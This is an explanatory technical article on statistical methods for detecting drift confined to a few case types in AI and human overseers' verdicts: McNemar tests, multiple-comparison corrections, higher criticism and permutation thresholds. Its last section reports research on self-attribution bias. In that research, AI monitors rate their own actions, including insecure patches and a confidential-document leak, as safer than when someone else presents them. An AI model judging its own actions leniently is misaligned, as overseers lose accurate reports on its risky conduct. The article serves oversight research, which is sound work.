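# Detecting judgment drift confined to a few case types: multiple comparisons against sensitivity

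## What a drift audit compares, and how it can miss a local change

An overseer is a person or AI model whose verdicts on an AI's work other people rely on. Overseers grade answers, review AI-written code and decide whether an automated agent behaved properly. Many are now large language models (LLMs), an arrangement researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge".

An overseer's verdicts can change when a provider ships a new version of the model, someone rewrites its instructions, or a human reviewer gets tired or picks up a colleague's habits. A drift audit checks for drift, a systematic change in an overseer's verdicts on the same cases between two points in time. Drift is fairly easy to detect when the overseer becomes stricter or more lenient across the board. It is much harder to detect when the overseer changes on one narrow kind of case, such as an AI's account of its own actions, and judges everything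 else as before. A single overall comparison can miss such a change because it averages the affected verdicts with all the others. Testing each kind of case separately creates the multiple comparisons problem: with enough tests, some will show a change by chance.

### The same cases, judged twice

An audit starts from a snapshot, which is either a fixed earlier version of the overseer or the stored record of its verdicts. If the overseer is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the auditor can keep the old version and run it again. If the overseer is a human, the auditor has only the record. The provider of a commercial model can silently change how it serves even a dated version, as Zhang and Yang (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, so stored verdicts are the safer snapshot for these models too.

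The old and new versions of the overseer then judge the same frozen cases. If the cases changed too, the auditor couldn't tell whether a difference in verdicts came from the overseer or from the cases. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" for the reverse problem, where a score changes because someone replaced the judge, even though the answers stayed the same. A snapshot comparison detects only that verdicts changed, and the change may be an improvement. To learn whether the new verdicts are closer to a human standard or further from it, the auditor needs an anchor set, which is a fixed set of cases with frozen human labels that the current overseer judges again at intervals. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, builds a monitoring method on such a set and tests separately for a judge that has become more lenient and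 one that has become harsher.

Suppose each verdict is a pass or a fail. On most cases the two versions agree, and the auditor sets those aside. A case that went from fail to pass is a flip toward leniency; one that went from pass to fail is a flip toward strictness. Since the auditor compares each case only with itself, it does not matter that some cases are harder than others. *Context Over Content* (2026), which used the same pairing to compare two framings of a judge's instructions, describes each item as its own control. (Where the overseer gives scores, the auditor averages the differences in score instead.)

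Some flips are due to chance. AI judges usually generate their text partly at random, so the same version can give different verdicts on the same case. When Zhang and Yang replaced one version of the Qwen model with the next, 37 percent of the top-rated research proposals changed, but 24 to 29 percent also changed when a single version scored the pool twice.

The method still works because this noise has no direction. If an unchanged overseer passes a case 70 percent of the time, the chance of a fail followed by a pass is 0.3 × 0.7, and the chance of a pass followed by a fail is 0.7 × 0.3, so both are 0.21. In the long run, noise therefore adds equal numbers of flips in each direction, and drift appears as a surplus in one direction. McNemar's test, the standard tool for paired verdicts, checks whether that surplus is larger than coin tosses would plausibly produce.

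This is also why the auditor has to count flips in both directions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) counts only "negative flips", answers that an older model got right and a newer one gets wrong. That is reasonable in that study because the answers are reproducible. With a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run, a one-sided count would mix drift with noise. Rechecking only the cases that the old version failed has the same problem, since any flip among them must be toward leniency.

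### Case types, overseers and criteria

A cell is one combination of case type, overseer and criterion. The invented audit below has three case types, two overseers and two criteria, which makes 12 cells of 100 cases each. Each entry gives flips toward leniency, then flips toward strictness.

| Case type | Human reviewer, accuracy | Human reviewer, honesty | AI judge, accuracy | AI judge, honesty |
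|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 5 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 4 / 3 |
| Medical answers | 4 / 6 | 5 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 3 / 4 |
| An AI's assessments of its own actions | 6 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 14 / 4 |

Eleven cells look like noise. In the bottom right cell, the AI judge flipped 14 cases toward leniency and 4 toward strictness, a net shift toward leniency of 10 cases in 100.

The number of cells grows quickly. A third overseer would bring the table to 18 cells, and adding a third criterion as well would bring it to 27. Li crosses six topics with five scoring criteria to monitor a single AI product, which gives 30 cells. An audit of several overseers can reach 480.

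### How a test can go wrong

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. For the bottom right cell, the model is that nothing has changed and each flip is equally likely to go either way. Under that model, 18 flips would split 14 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time, so p is about 0.03.

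The p-value describes how surprising the data would be if the judge had not changed. It does not mean there is a 3 percent chance that the judge is unchanged, a misreading the Association's statement warns against. It also does not measure how large a change is.

By convention, an auditor raises an alarm when p falls below 0.05. A false alarm is an alarm about an overseer that has not drifted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives an example, though it tests models' behaviour and not an overseer's verdicts. Kaplan put the same questions about self-interest to each of 40 model configurations twice, so every true difference was zero. Two of the 40 comparisons were significant, the number expected at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

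A miss occurs when the overseer has drifted but the auditor raises no alarm. Power is the probability that a test detects a shift of a stated size. A test with 80 percent power against a ten-point shift misses two in ten such shifts, but the same test may have almost no power against a one-point shift.

A family is the set of tests over which the auditor wants to control false alarms jointly. Yang and colleagues treated 18 comparisons between neighbouring judge models as one family. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in the family. If twelve independent tests each carry a 5 percent risk and nothing has drifted, this rate is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent.

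Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than controlling the familywise error rate, which is the chance of raising any false alarm. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) defines the false discovery rate as the expected proportion of false rejections, which in an audit is the expected share of alarms that are false. If an audit raises 20 alarms and one is expected to be false, the rate is 5 percent. If no cell has drifted, every alarm is false and the two rates are equal. If some cells have drifted, the false discovery rate is lower, so a method that controls only this rate can raise more alarms.

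### Dilution

The whole table contains 1,200 pairs of verdicts, with 66 flips toward leniency and 56 toward strictness. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40 percent of the time, so an auditor who runs only the overall test finds no significant drift.

The arithmetic behind this is short:

overall shift = share of cases affected × local shift

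Here one cell in twelve has shifted by 10 percentage points, so the pooled shift is 1/12 × 10, or about 0.8 points. The pooled data still contain the surplus of ten lenient flips, but it is harder to detect against 122 flips than against the 18 in its own cell. This shrinking of a local shift when it is pooled with cases that did not shift is called dilution.

The formula is familiar from online experiments, in which a company shows two versions of a website to different users. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) discusses experiments on Microsoft's search engine, where some features affect less than 0.1 percent of traffic. Microsoft required a separate analysis of the affected traffic for any feature that reached less than 20 percent of the total.

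The formula assumes that nothing changed in the rest of the data. If other cases moved the opposite way, the shifts cancel each other as well as being diluted. Zhang and Yang found this in a newer Gemma judge that was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The share must also match the way the auditor takes the average. Deng and Hu give an example in which one user saves 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions and another saves 20 in one of ten. The saving is 26 milliseconds when averaged over each user's sessions and then over the two users, but multiplying the average effect by the average share gives 18. An audit that averages within groups before averaging across them can go wrong in the same way.

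The website engineers have an easier task in one respect, because they know which sessions triggered the new feature and can look there. A drift auditor usually does not know which cell has changed and has to check them all.

### Why looking everywhere is not enough

Looking everywhere in the small audit takes twelve tests, so the p-value of 0.03 needs a second look. With twelve tests, one p-value that low is not very surprising even if nothing has drifted. Medical research has the same problem. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its guidance that false conclusions become more likely as a trial measures more outcomes, unless the analysis adjusts for their number. Wasserstein and Lazar go further and say that nobody can draw valid conclusions from a p-value without at least knowing how many analyses the researchers ran and which ones.

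Repeating an audit over time also adds tests. Li simulated the common industry practice of rechecking the gap between judge and human labels at the 5 percent level every time a new observation arrives. On one of the two datasets, this raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams where nothing had changed.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The simplest version divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5 percent. For twelve cells, the threshold becomes 0.0042. The split of 14 to 4 is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.0042; the 18 flips would have had to split at least 16 to 2. Controlling the false discovery rate does not help here either, because Benjamini and Hochberg's method relaxes the threshold when several cells have small p-values, and here only one does.

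The auditor of this small table can run one test and dilute the shift, run twelve uncorrected tests and accept a high risk of false alarms, or correct the twelve tests and miss the shift again. Published audits face the same trade-off. Zhang and Yang measured a shift toward strictness in the Gemma judge with a p-value of about 0.045, but it was no longer significant after a false discovery rate correction across eleven tests. Two of the 18 comparisons by Yang and colleagues remained significant after correction.

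Li tests each topic and criterion separately when monitoring the quality of the AI product, because a pooled test never detected a mild decline in a single topic at any of the sampling rates tried. When monitoring the judge, however, Li pools all topics, since splitting the anchor set by topic would have left fewer cases for each test and required a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. Li acknowledges that pooling makes the test weaker against a judge that has changed only on, say, code-heavy items. The choice is therefore defensible only if judges mostly drift on all topics together.

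### What each error costs

After a false alarm, someone has to at least pull the flipped cases, reread them and work out whether the overseer or chance produced the pattern. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label a fresh sample of about 300 items every week. A drift alarm triggers a re-tuning of the judge, and the new scoring instructions then wait for manual review while the team keeps the old ones in case it needs to roll back. That work is wasted if nothing had drifted. An unneeded rollback can also do harm, because it discards a newer overseer that may have been better. A team that has investigated several false alarms will probably take the next alarm less seriously.

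When an audit misses a change, nobody investigates and the changed overseer stays in use. The shift then applies to every later verdict in the affected cell. In the invented audit, an AI judge grading the honesty of an AI's reports about itself would keep passing accounts it used to fail, and AI models already tend to be lenient in such cases.

Whether a missed change or a false alarm is worse depends on the cell. Kaplan notes that when missing an unsafe model is the worse mistake, a monitor should aim for more than the conventional 80 percent power, which requires more test questions. The same applies to an overseer. A few wasted investigations are acceptable where its verdict is the last check before an AI acts, but hard to justify where it grades the tone of film recommendations.

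## An audit of 480 cells in which one has shifted

The audit in this section has 480 cells, compared with twelve in the earlier table, one for each combination of 40 case types, three overseers and four criteria. The auditor has 200 frozen cases of each type, and the old and new versions of every overseer judge each case on all four criteria. This produces 96,000 pairs of verdicts on 8,000 cases.

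In every cell, 18 percent of verdicts flip between the two versions. In 479 cells, 9 percent flip toward leniency and 9 percent toward strictness, so the flips are noise. In the last cell, one overseer grades an AI's assessments of its own actions on one criterion. There, 13 percent of verdicts flip toward leniency and 5 percent toward strictness, so the overseer has become more lenient by 8 percentage points. Because the numbers are invented, we know the right answer and can calculate how often each method would catch the shift.

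### The test for one cell

Give each case a score of +1 if its verdict flipped toward leniency, −1 if it flipped toward strictness and 0 if it stayed the same. The average score is the shift, here 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.08. To judge whether 0.08 is a lot, the auditor needs the standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into the average. The squared score is 1 for every flip and 0 for every other case. If the overseer has not drifted, the average score is zero, and the variance of a single score is therefore just the flip rate. This gives

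standard error = √(flip rate / number of cases) = √(0.18 / 200) = 0.03

and the shift divided by its standard error is z = 0.08 / 0.03 = 2.67. Counting flips gives the same answer. The cell has 26 lenient flips and 10 strict ones, and (26 − 10) / √36 = 2.67. Quinn McNemar published the square of this ratio as a test in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the version used here, which they apply to language models that engineers have compressed to run more cheaply.

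The calculation does not use the 164 cases on which the two versions agree. If an auditor ignored the pairing and compared the two overall pass rates as if they came from different cases, the test would be less sensitive. With a pass rate near one half, the standard error would be 0.05 and z only 1.6.

If nothing has changed, z exceeds 1.645 about 5 percent of the time, so 1.645 is the threshold for a single test at the 5 percent level. This test is one-sided and flags only shifts toward leniency. An auditor who also wants to detect shifts toward strictness has to divide the 5 percent between the two directions and loses some power in each.

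These figures approximate the distribution of z with a normal curve. For a split of 26 to 10, the normal curve gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0038, while the exact calculation with coin tosses gives 0.0057. The exact test is more conservative because flips come in whole numbers. With 36 flips, the auditor must require at least 24 lenient ones to keep the false-alarm rate below 5 percent, and an unchanged overseer would produce that many only 3.3 percent of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a compromise, the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it also gives 0.0038. The rest of this section uses the normal curve.

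If the auditor repeated the audit many times, z in the shifted cell would vary around 2.67 with a standard deviation of about 1. It would exceed 1.645 in 85 percent of the repeats, so a single test has 85 percent power.

### One pooled test, or 480 separate ones

Pooling all 96,000 pairs dilutes the shift to 8/480, or 0.017 percentage points. The standard error shrinks by a much smaller factor, to 0.137 points, so the pooled z is 0.12 (2.67 divided by the square root of 480). The pooled test is close to useless here because its power is about 6 percent, and it would raise an alarm 5 percent of the time even if nothing had shifted.

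Kübler and colleagues found a real case of this when they ran six benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights. Over about 25,000 questions, 577 answers went from right to wrong and 549 from wrong to right, for a pooled p-value of 0.21. Pooling hid a lopsided result on one benchmark of difficult science questions, where 17 of the 21 flips were from right to wrong. When they tested the largest z among the six benchmarks, correcting for its selection as the largest, the p-value was 0.014. This evidence is modest, because they examined ten variants of the model, and one p-value that low among ten would not be very surprising.

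Running 480 separate tests at the 5 percent level restores the 85 percent power. It also produces about 24 false alarms, because each of the 479 unchanged cells has a 5 percent chance of triggering one. The auditor gets a list of about 25 cells, of which at most one has drifted.

Picking the most extreme cell from the list would usually select one that has not drifted. On average, about two unchanged cells will have a z above 2.67, and the largest z among the 479 unchanged cells is typically about 3.

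### Bonferroni and Holm

Dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests, as in the twelve-cell audit, is known as the Bonferroni correction, after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni. It works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm can never exceed the sum of the chances for each test. With 480 tests, each p-value must fall below 0.000104, which corresponds to z = 3.71. The shifted cell passes that threshold only 15 percent of the time. (A two-sided version has 11 percent power.)

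A z of 3.71 corresponds to an observed shift of 11.1 percentage points. The true shift is 8 points, so the auditor detects it only when chance adds at least 3.1 more. Whenever this cell triggers an alarm, the observed shift will therefore be larger than the true one. Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward a group average, can reduce this bias.

Holm's procedure is a refinement that never does worse:

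1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/480. If it is larger, stop and raise no alarms.
3. Otherwise raise an alarm for that cell and compare the next p-value with 0.05/479, the one after with 0.05/478, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that is too large.

The reasoning is that once the auditor has accepted one cell as shifted, a false alarm could occur in only the other 479. In this audit the procedure is no more sensitive than Bonferroni's, because its first step is the same and there is only one shift to find. Even after twelve correct alarms, the threshold would fall only from 3.71 to 3.70.

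Holm's procedure is more useful in small families of tests. *Species-Level Reconfiguration and Retrospective Bridging Assessment of a Multiplex PCR Panel* compares two versions of a laboratory test for urinary infections on the same 743 specimens, the same design as a drift audit. It uses one McNemar test for each target and applies Holm's procedure separately to the pathogens and the drug-resistance markers. An auditor could similarly reserve part of the error budget for one suspect case type, as long as they do so before anyone looks at the data.

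Cells with too few flips to reach the Bonferroni threshold may not need to count toward the correction. If a cell had only 13 flips and all were lenient, the exact p-value would be 1/8,192, or 0.00012, which is above the threshold of 0.000104, so the cell could never raise a false alarm. Westfall, Troendle and Pennello (2010), in *Multiple McNemar Tests*, developed a correction that can account for such cells because it uses the exact distribution of every test statistic. It would make no difference in the worked audit, where every cell has 36 flips, but some AI judges give nearly the same verdicts every time, and many of their cells would have very few flips.

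### What the correction costs in cases

An auditor who wants 80 percent power needs an expected z that is 0.84 above the threshold. Solving for the number of cases gives

cases per cell = flip rate × ((threshold + 0.84) / shift)²

Detecting the shift takes 174 cases per case type with a single uncorrected test and about 580 with the Bonferroni threshold. Since each case type needs its own cases, the correction increases the audit from roughly 7,000 cases to 23,000. An AI judge may be able to judge that many, but one of the three overseers could be a human reviewer, who may not.

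The number of cases needed per cell grows slowly with the number of cells. The same calculation gives about 340 cases per cell for a family of 12 cells and about 730 for a family of 4,800. A finer audit needs more cases mostly because there are more cells to fill, and only slightly because the threshold is stricter.

An auditor can gain power with less work than it takes to collect more cases of the same kind. Cases that never flip take time to run but add no information, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing them. They ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This almost halved the benchmark, but the remaining questions contained 86 and 89 percent of the flips that two compressed versions of the model produced. If the auditor replaced the 200 cases in each cell with 200 that flip twice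 as often, and the shift doubled too, the expected z would rise from 2.67 to 3.77, and power with the Bonferroni correction would rise from 15 to 52 percent. However, this removes all the cases on which the old overseer was firm, so the auditor will not find out if the new version has reversed some of those verdicts.

The auditor can also test in two stages. The auditor first runs the 480 uncorrected tests and takes the 25 or so cells that raise an alarm. Both versions of the overseer then judge 400 fresh cases in each of these cells, and the auditor applies a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests to the fresh verdicts only. The overall power is about 69 percent, and the second stage adds 10,000 pairs of verdicts, about a tenth as many as in the original audit. This works only if the old version can still be run or the auditor held back some of its stored verdicts.

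### Controlling the false discovery rate

An auditor who can tolerate a few false alarms among many correct ones may prefer to control the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, here at a rate of 10 percent, has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each its own threshold, its rank times 0.10/480. The threshold is 0.00021 for the smallest p-value, 0.00042 for the second smallest and 0.0025 for the twelfth.
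3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Raise an alarm for that cell and for every cell with a smaller p-value, including any that missed their own thresholds.

The extra power comes from the last step, in which a cell that would have failed alone can pass because enough other cells have small p-values.

When only one cell has shifted, usually no other cell has a p-value small enough to loosen the threshold, so the shifted cell has to meet the threshold for rank one, which is 0.10/480, or z = 3.53. The power is then about 19 percent, plus a point or so because an unchanged cell occasionally has a very small p-value too. Most of the small advantage over Bonferroni's 15 percent comes from tolerating a 10 percent error rate instead of 5, since at 5 percent the rank-one threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

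The method has to be this strict when only one cell has shifted. If the auditor raises one correct alarm and one false one, half the alarms are false, far above the permitted 10 percent. A false alarm fits within that limit only when there are many correct ones.

Now suppose that the drift affects all three overseers on all four criteria, shifting all twelve self-assessment cells by 8 points. If the cells are independent, each has about a 35 percent chance of raising an alarm under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, compared with 15 percent under Bonferroni's or Holm's. The auditor would find about four of the twelve instead of about two.

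Which method to use therefore depends on what the auditor will do with the list. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, which compares AI image models on the same photographs, applies Holm's procedure to ten tests meant to confirm a result and Benjamini and Hochberg's to the exploratory tests, with the two families declared in advance. A drift audit could do the same, using Holm's stricter correction for cells where an alarm would lead to a rollback and Benjamini and Hochberg's looser one for cells that someone will only reread.

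### Has anything moved?

So far the auditor has been trying to find out which cell moved. The auditor could instead ask only whether any cell has moved. Knowing that can be useful on its own, for example if any evidence of drift is enough to hold back a new version of an overseer. It can also be easier to find out, because many weak signals can add up to strong evidence even when no single cell stands out.

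Several tests can combine the 480 results into one answer. The pooled test adds up the flips. Another uses only the largest z and compares it with the largest that 480 unchanged cells would produce. A third adds the squares of all the z values. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, which gives extra weight to small ones. The table shows the power of each test at the 5 percent level if the cells are independent.

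| What has moved | Pooled test | Largest z | Sum of squared z | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell, by 8 points | 6% | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| Twelve cells, by 8 points each | 43% | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| All 480 cells, by half a point each | 98% | 9% | 11% | 95% |

The largest z is the best of the four at detecting a lone shift, but it raises an alarm only 19 percent of the time, and some of those alarms come from an unchanged cell that happened to have a high z. The sum of squares does badly because the shifted cell adds only about 7 to a total that varies by about 31 by chance. The ranking reverses when every cell has moved slightly in the same direction. The pooled test is almost certain to raise an alarm in that case, while the sum of squares is weak because squaring discards the direction of each shift.

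Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with up to 20 benchmarks. They suggest running the pooled test, the largest z and Fisher's method side by side, which can raise the chance of a false alarm to three times the nominal level. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, instead combine the largest z with the sum of squares, testing each at half the nominal level. In their simulations with 50,000 tests, this hybrid performed well whether the shifts were few or many.

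When the largest z exceeds the threshold, it also shows the auditor which cell to investigate, without adding false alarms. An alarm from any of the other three tests leaves the auditor with 480 candidates.

### Higher criticism and the detection boundary

When the number of shifted cells is somewhere between one and hundreds, slightly too many z values are high but none stands out. Higher criticism is a test designed for this range. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

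In the worked audit, chance would produce 24 significant cells at the 5 percent level, give or take about 5. Finding 34 would therefore be notable, even if the auditor could not say which of them were real. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this comparison from the 5 percent level to all levels at once. If p(k) is the k-th smallest of the 480 p-values, the statistic is the largest value, over k, of

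(k − 480 p(k)) / √(480 p(k) (1 − p(k)))

This is the number of p-values at or below p(k), minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of that number.

Donoho and Jin also worked out how large a shift has to be before any test can detect it. They suppose that there are n tests, that a fraction n^(−β) of them have shifted, and that each of these has an expected z of √(2r ln n). A higher β means fewer shifted cells, and a higher r means larger shifts. As n grows, there is a sharp boundary:

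r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

The best possible test separates drift from no drift almost without error above the boundary, while every test does little better than guessing below it. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without knowing β or r. Donoho and Jin proved that the second formula gives the boundary for both the largest z and Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure over the whole range, so these two methods match higher criticism for very rare shifts and do worse for less rare ones. Fisher's method fails throughout this range.

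With one shifted cell in 480, β is 1 and r must be 1, so the expected z must be about √(2 ln 480), or 3.5. The shifted cell, at 2.67, is well short of that. With twelve shifted cells, β is about 0.60 and r about 0.10, so each shifted cell needs an expected z of only 1.1, or 1.3 if the test uses only the largest z.

The figure of 1.1 is too low to plan an audit around, because the boundary describes the limit as the number of tests goes to infinity and is a poor guide at 480. If twelve cells had an expected z of 1.1, even an ideal test that knew the size and number of the shifts in advance would have only about 20 percent power, by a rough calculation. A test based on the largest z would need an expected z of about 2.5 in each of the twelve cells to reach 80 percent power, roughly twice the boundary. The figure for a lone cell is less misleading, but the Bonferroni test still has only about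 42 percent power at an expected z of 3.5.

The theory becomes accurate slowly as the number of tests grows. In one of Donoho and Jin's examples above the boundary, the expected signal was still smaller than the typical noise level with ten billion tests. They left open whether the theory describes practice in small samples.

Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher criticism*, looked at more realistic numbers of tests. With 400 tests, the asymptotic formula puts the threshold for higher criticism at about 1.9, but the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5 percent is 4.83, because a single unusually small p-value can make the statistic very large. At that threshold, the smallest p-value can raise an alarm alone only if it is below about 0.04 divided by the number of tests. Bonferroni requires it to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, so higher criticism is slightly worse at detecting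 a lone shift.

Li and Siegmund's simulations with 400 tests also suggest how much power higher criticism has when more cells have shifted. With about four shifted tests at an expected z near 4, it had 91 percent power, four points more than a related method, the Berk–Jones statistic. With about 40 at an expected z near 1.5, it had 54 percent power, while Berk–Jones had 76 percent. Berk–Jones is therefore the safer choice at this scale. A modified form of higher criticism that ignores the very smallest p-values had just 51 percent power in the first case, so it is a poor choice for an auditor who fears a narrow shift.

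The theory does apply to comparisons of counts. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, studied how to tell whether two long tables of counts come from the same source when only a few unknown categories may differ, for example to judge whether two texts have the same author. A drift audit has this form if one table lists the lenient flips in each cell and the other lists the strict flips. For each category, they test whether the total splits between the tables more unevenly than coin tosses would, which is McNemar's test again, and then apply higher criticism to the p-values.

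Donoho and Kipnis's boundary for tables with high counts is the same as Donoho and Jin's when both are expressed on the scale of z. It looks twice as high because Donoho and Kipnis measure a shift against the noise in one table, while z measures it against the noise in the difference between the two tables. They confirmed the boundary in simulations with 100,000 categories and found, as in the earlier theory, that a Bonferroni test is just as good once β exceeds 3/4. With 480 cells, that means fewer than about five shifted cells. The result for high counts also assumes that typical counts are much larger than the logarithm of the number of categories. In the worked audit, the typical count is 18 and the logarithm is about 6, so the assumption holds only loosely.

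Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found similar thresholds for regression models. Methods based on sums of squares are close to optimal when more than about √n of the n possible effects are real, and multiple comparisons are optimal when fewer than about the fourth root of n are. For 480 cells, these thresholds would be about 22 and 5. Higher criticism would have a clear theoretical advantage only when between 5 and 22 cells have shifted, a range that includes the twelve-cell scenario.

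Even there, higher criticism's advantage depends on all shifts being the same size, which is unlikely in real drift. Li and Fithian let the sizes vary and show that, when shifts are sparse, the largest z reaches the same boundary as higher criticism if large shifts are not too rare (formally, if the distribution of sizes has a tail no lighter than a normal curve's). An overseer that has become more lenient about self-assessments will probably have changed more on honesty than on, say, clarity, so the auditor loses little by using the simpler test. Li and Fithian add that even slight correlations between p-values can make higher criticism raise far too many false alarms, a serious drawback in a drift audit, where correlations are almost unavoidable.

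### When several verdicts come from the same case

In the worked audit, each case receives twelve verdicts from each snapshot, one from every overseer on every criterion. These verdicts are not independent, because an AI judge that scores accuracy, honesty and two other criteria in one response may read the case differently the next time and change several scores together.

Within one cell this causes no problem, because each case appears there only once. It matters as soon as the auditor pools criteria. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* encountered the same difficulty when comparing patients' answers with those of their relatives. Every pair of people answered several questions on each topic, so an ordinary McNemar test would have treated related answers as separate evidence and understated the standard error. The remedy is to add up the net flips within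 each case first. If d is the number of lenient flips minus the number of strict flips among a case's verdicts, then

z = (sum of d) / √(sum of d²)

If four criteria always flipped together, the true standard error would be twice the ordinary one. An auditor who ignored this would raise false alarms about 21 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Bonferroni's correction is valid for any kind of dependence between separate tests, but it is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. Correlation therefore lets the auditor use a less strict threshold. If the four criteria always agreed, the 480 tests would amount to only 120 different ones, and the significance level could be divided by 120 instead of 480.

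Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's permutation method lets the auditor find the threshold from the data. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" on a case's verdicts are arbitrary, and exchanging them should make no difference on average. The auditor tosses a coin for each of the 8,000 cases and, if it lands heads, swaps all twelve old verdicts on that case with the twelve new ones. The auditor then recalculates z in all 480 cells, records the largest, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The threshold is the value that only 5 percent of these largest z values exceed.

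The auditor must toss one coin per case, not one per verdict. If a flip on honesty usually comes with a flip on accuracy, exchanging all twelve verdicts together preserves that pattern in the shuffled data. A separate coin for each verdict would destroy it and bring the threshold back to roughly Bonferroni's. The method also accounts for flip counts being whole numbers, so the auditor does not have to rely on the normal curve.

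The threshold falls further when the z values of the four criteria are more strongly correlated. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it only from 3.71 to 3.70, because two moderately correlated values rarely reach such extremes together. A correlation of 0.9 lowers it to about 3.59 and raises the power to detect the shifted cell from 15 to 18 percent. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) describes the extreme case of perfect correlation within blocks of tests, where the auditor needs to correct only for the number of blocks. With 120 blocks, the threshold would be 3.34 and the power 25 percent. The worked audit could not reach this upper limit, because one criterion cannot drift alone if all four always agree.

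The swap is valid only if the old and new verdicts were produced in the same way. If the stored record contains the majority verdict of five runs and the new version judged each case once, the labels are not interchangeable even when the overseer is unchanged. The family-wise guarantee must also hold when some cells have shifted. Meinshausen and colleagues explain that it does if the p-values in the unchanged cells are distributed the same way whether or not other cells have shifted.

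They also proved that, as the number of tests grows, no other method with a single threshold for all tests can do better while controlling the family-wise error rate. Their proof requires the blocks of dependent tests to be small compared with the square root of the number of blocks. The worked audit comes reasonably close to meeting this condition if only the criteria are related, because it then has 120 blocks of four. If the overseers' verdicts are related too, it has 40 blocks of twelve, and the result offers little reassurance about power, although the control of false alarms is unaffected. The result also assumes that the auditor knows nothing else about how the tests group together. To do much better with the same 200 cases per cell, the auditor needs a reason to suspect particular cells before looking at the verdicts.

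## AI models that judge their own actions

Even before looking at any verdicts, auditors have reason to suspect drift in cases where a model judges its own actions. Research on AI judges has found that many models judge an action more leniently when they have just taken it than when someone else presents it to them. This bias varies widely in size between models, so a new version could have more or less of it than the old one while judging everything else as before.

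The bias can also change without a new model. Coding agents, AI models that write and run code with little supervision, often review their own changes before anyone merges them. A developer can request the review in a separate conversation or as a follow-up question in the original conversation. The follow-up can be cheaper because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. A team that switches to follow-ups to save money will change how the overseer judges its own actions, but probably not its other judgments.

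### One action in two settings

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in format on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The title is their name for a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it.

In the baseline, a user presents the action in a fresh conversation and asks for a rating on a ten-point scale. In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own last reply and the user then asks for the rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply. The effect on one action is

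Δ = rating as the model's own action − rating in a fresh conversation

Both ratings concern the same action, so its actual quality cancels out.

The clearest numbers come from patches that GPT-5 wrote for SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. Khullar and colleagues picked problems that a weaker model had failed, so that wrong patches would be common, and ran tests to find out which patches worked. When GPT-5 judged the patches in a fresh conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, which means that it ranked a randomly chosen passing patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99 percent of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, so GPT-5 put roughly one pair in ten in the wrong order, up from one in a hundred.

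The AUROC fell because most of the extra leniency went to failing patches. If GPT-5 had raised every rating by the same amount, their order, and therefore the AUROC, would not have changed.

In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues added code comments telling the model to write something insecure, and kept only the patches in which it complied. In one setting, a monitor was five times more likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the monitor's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction, with the higher rating given to its own action, were five to ten times less common.

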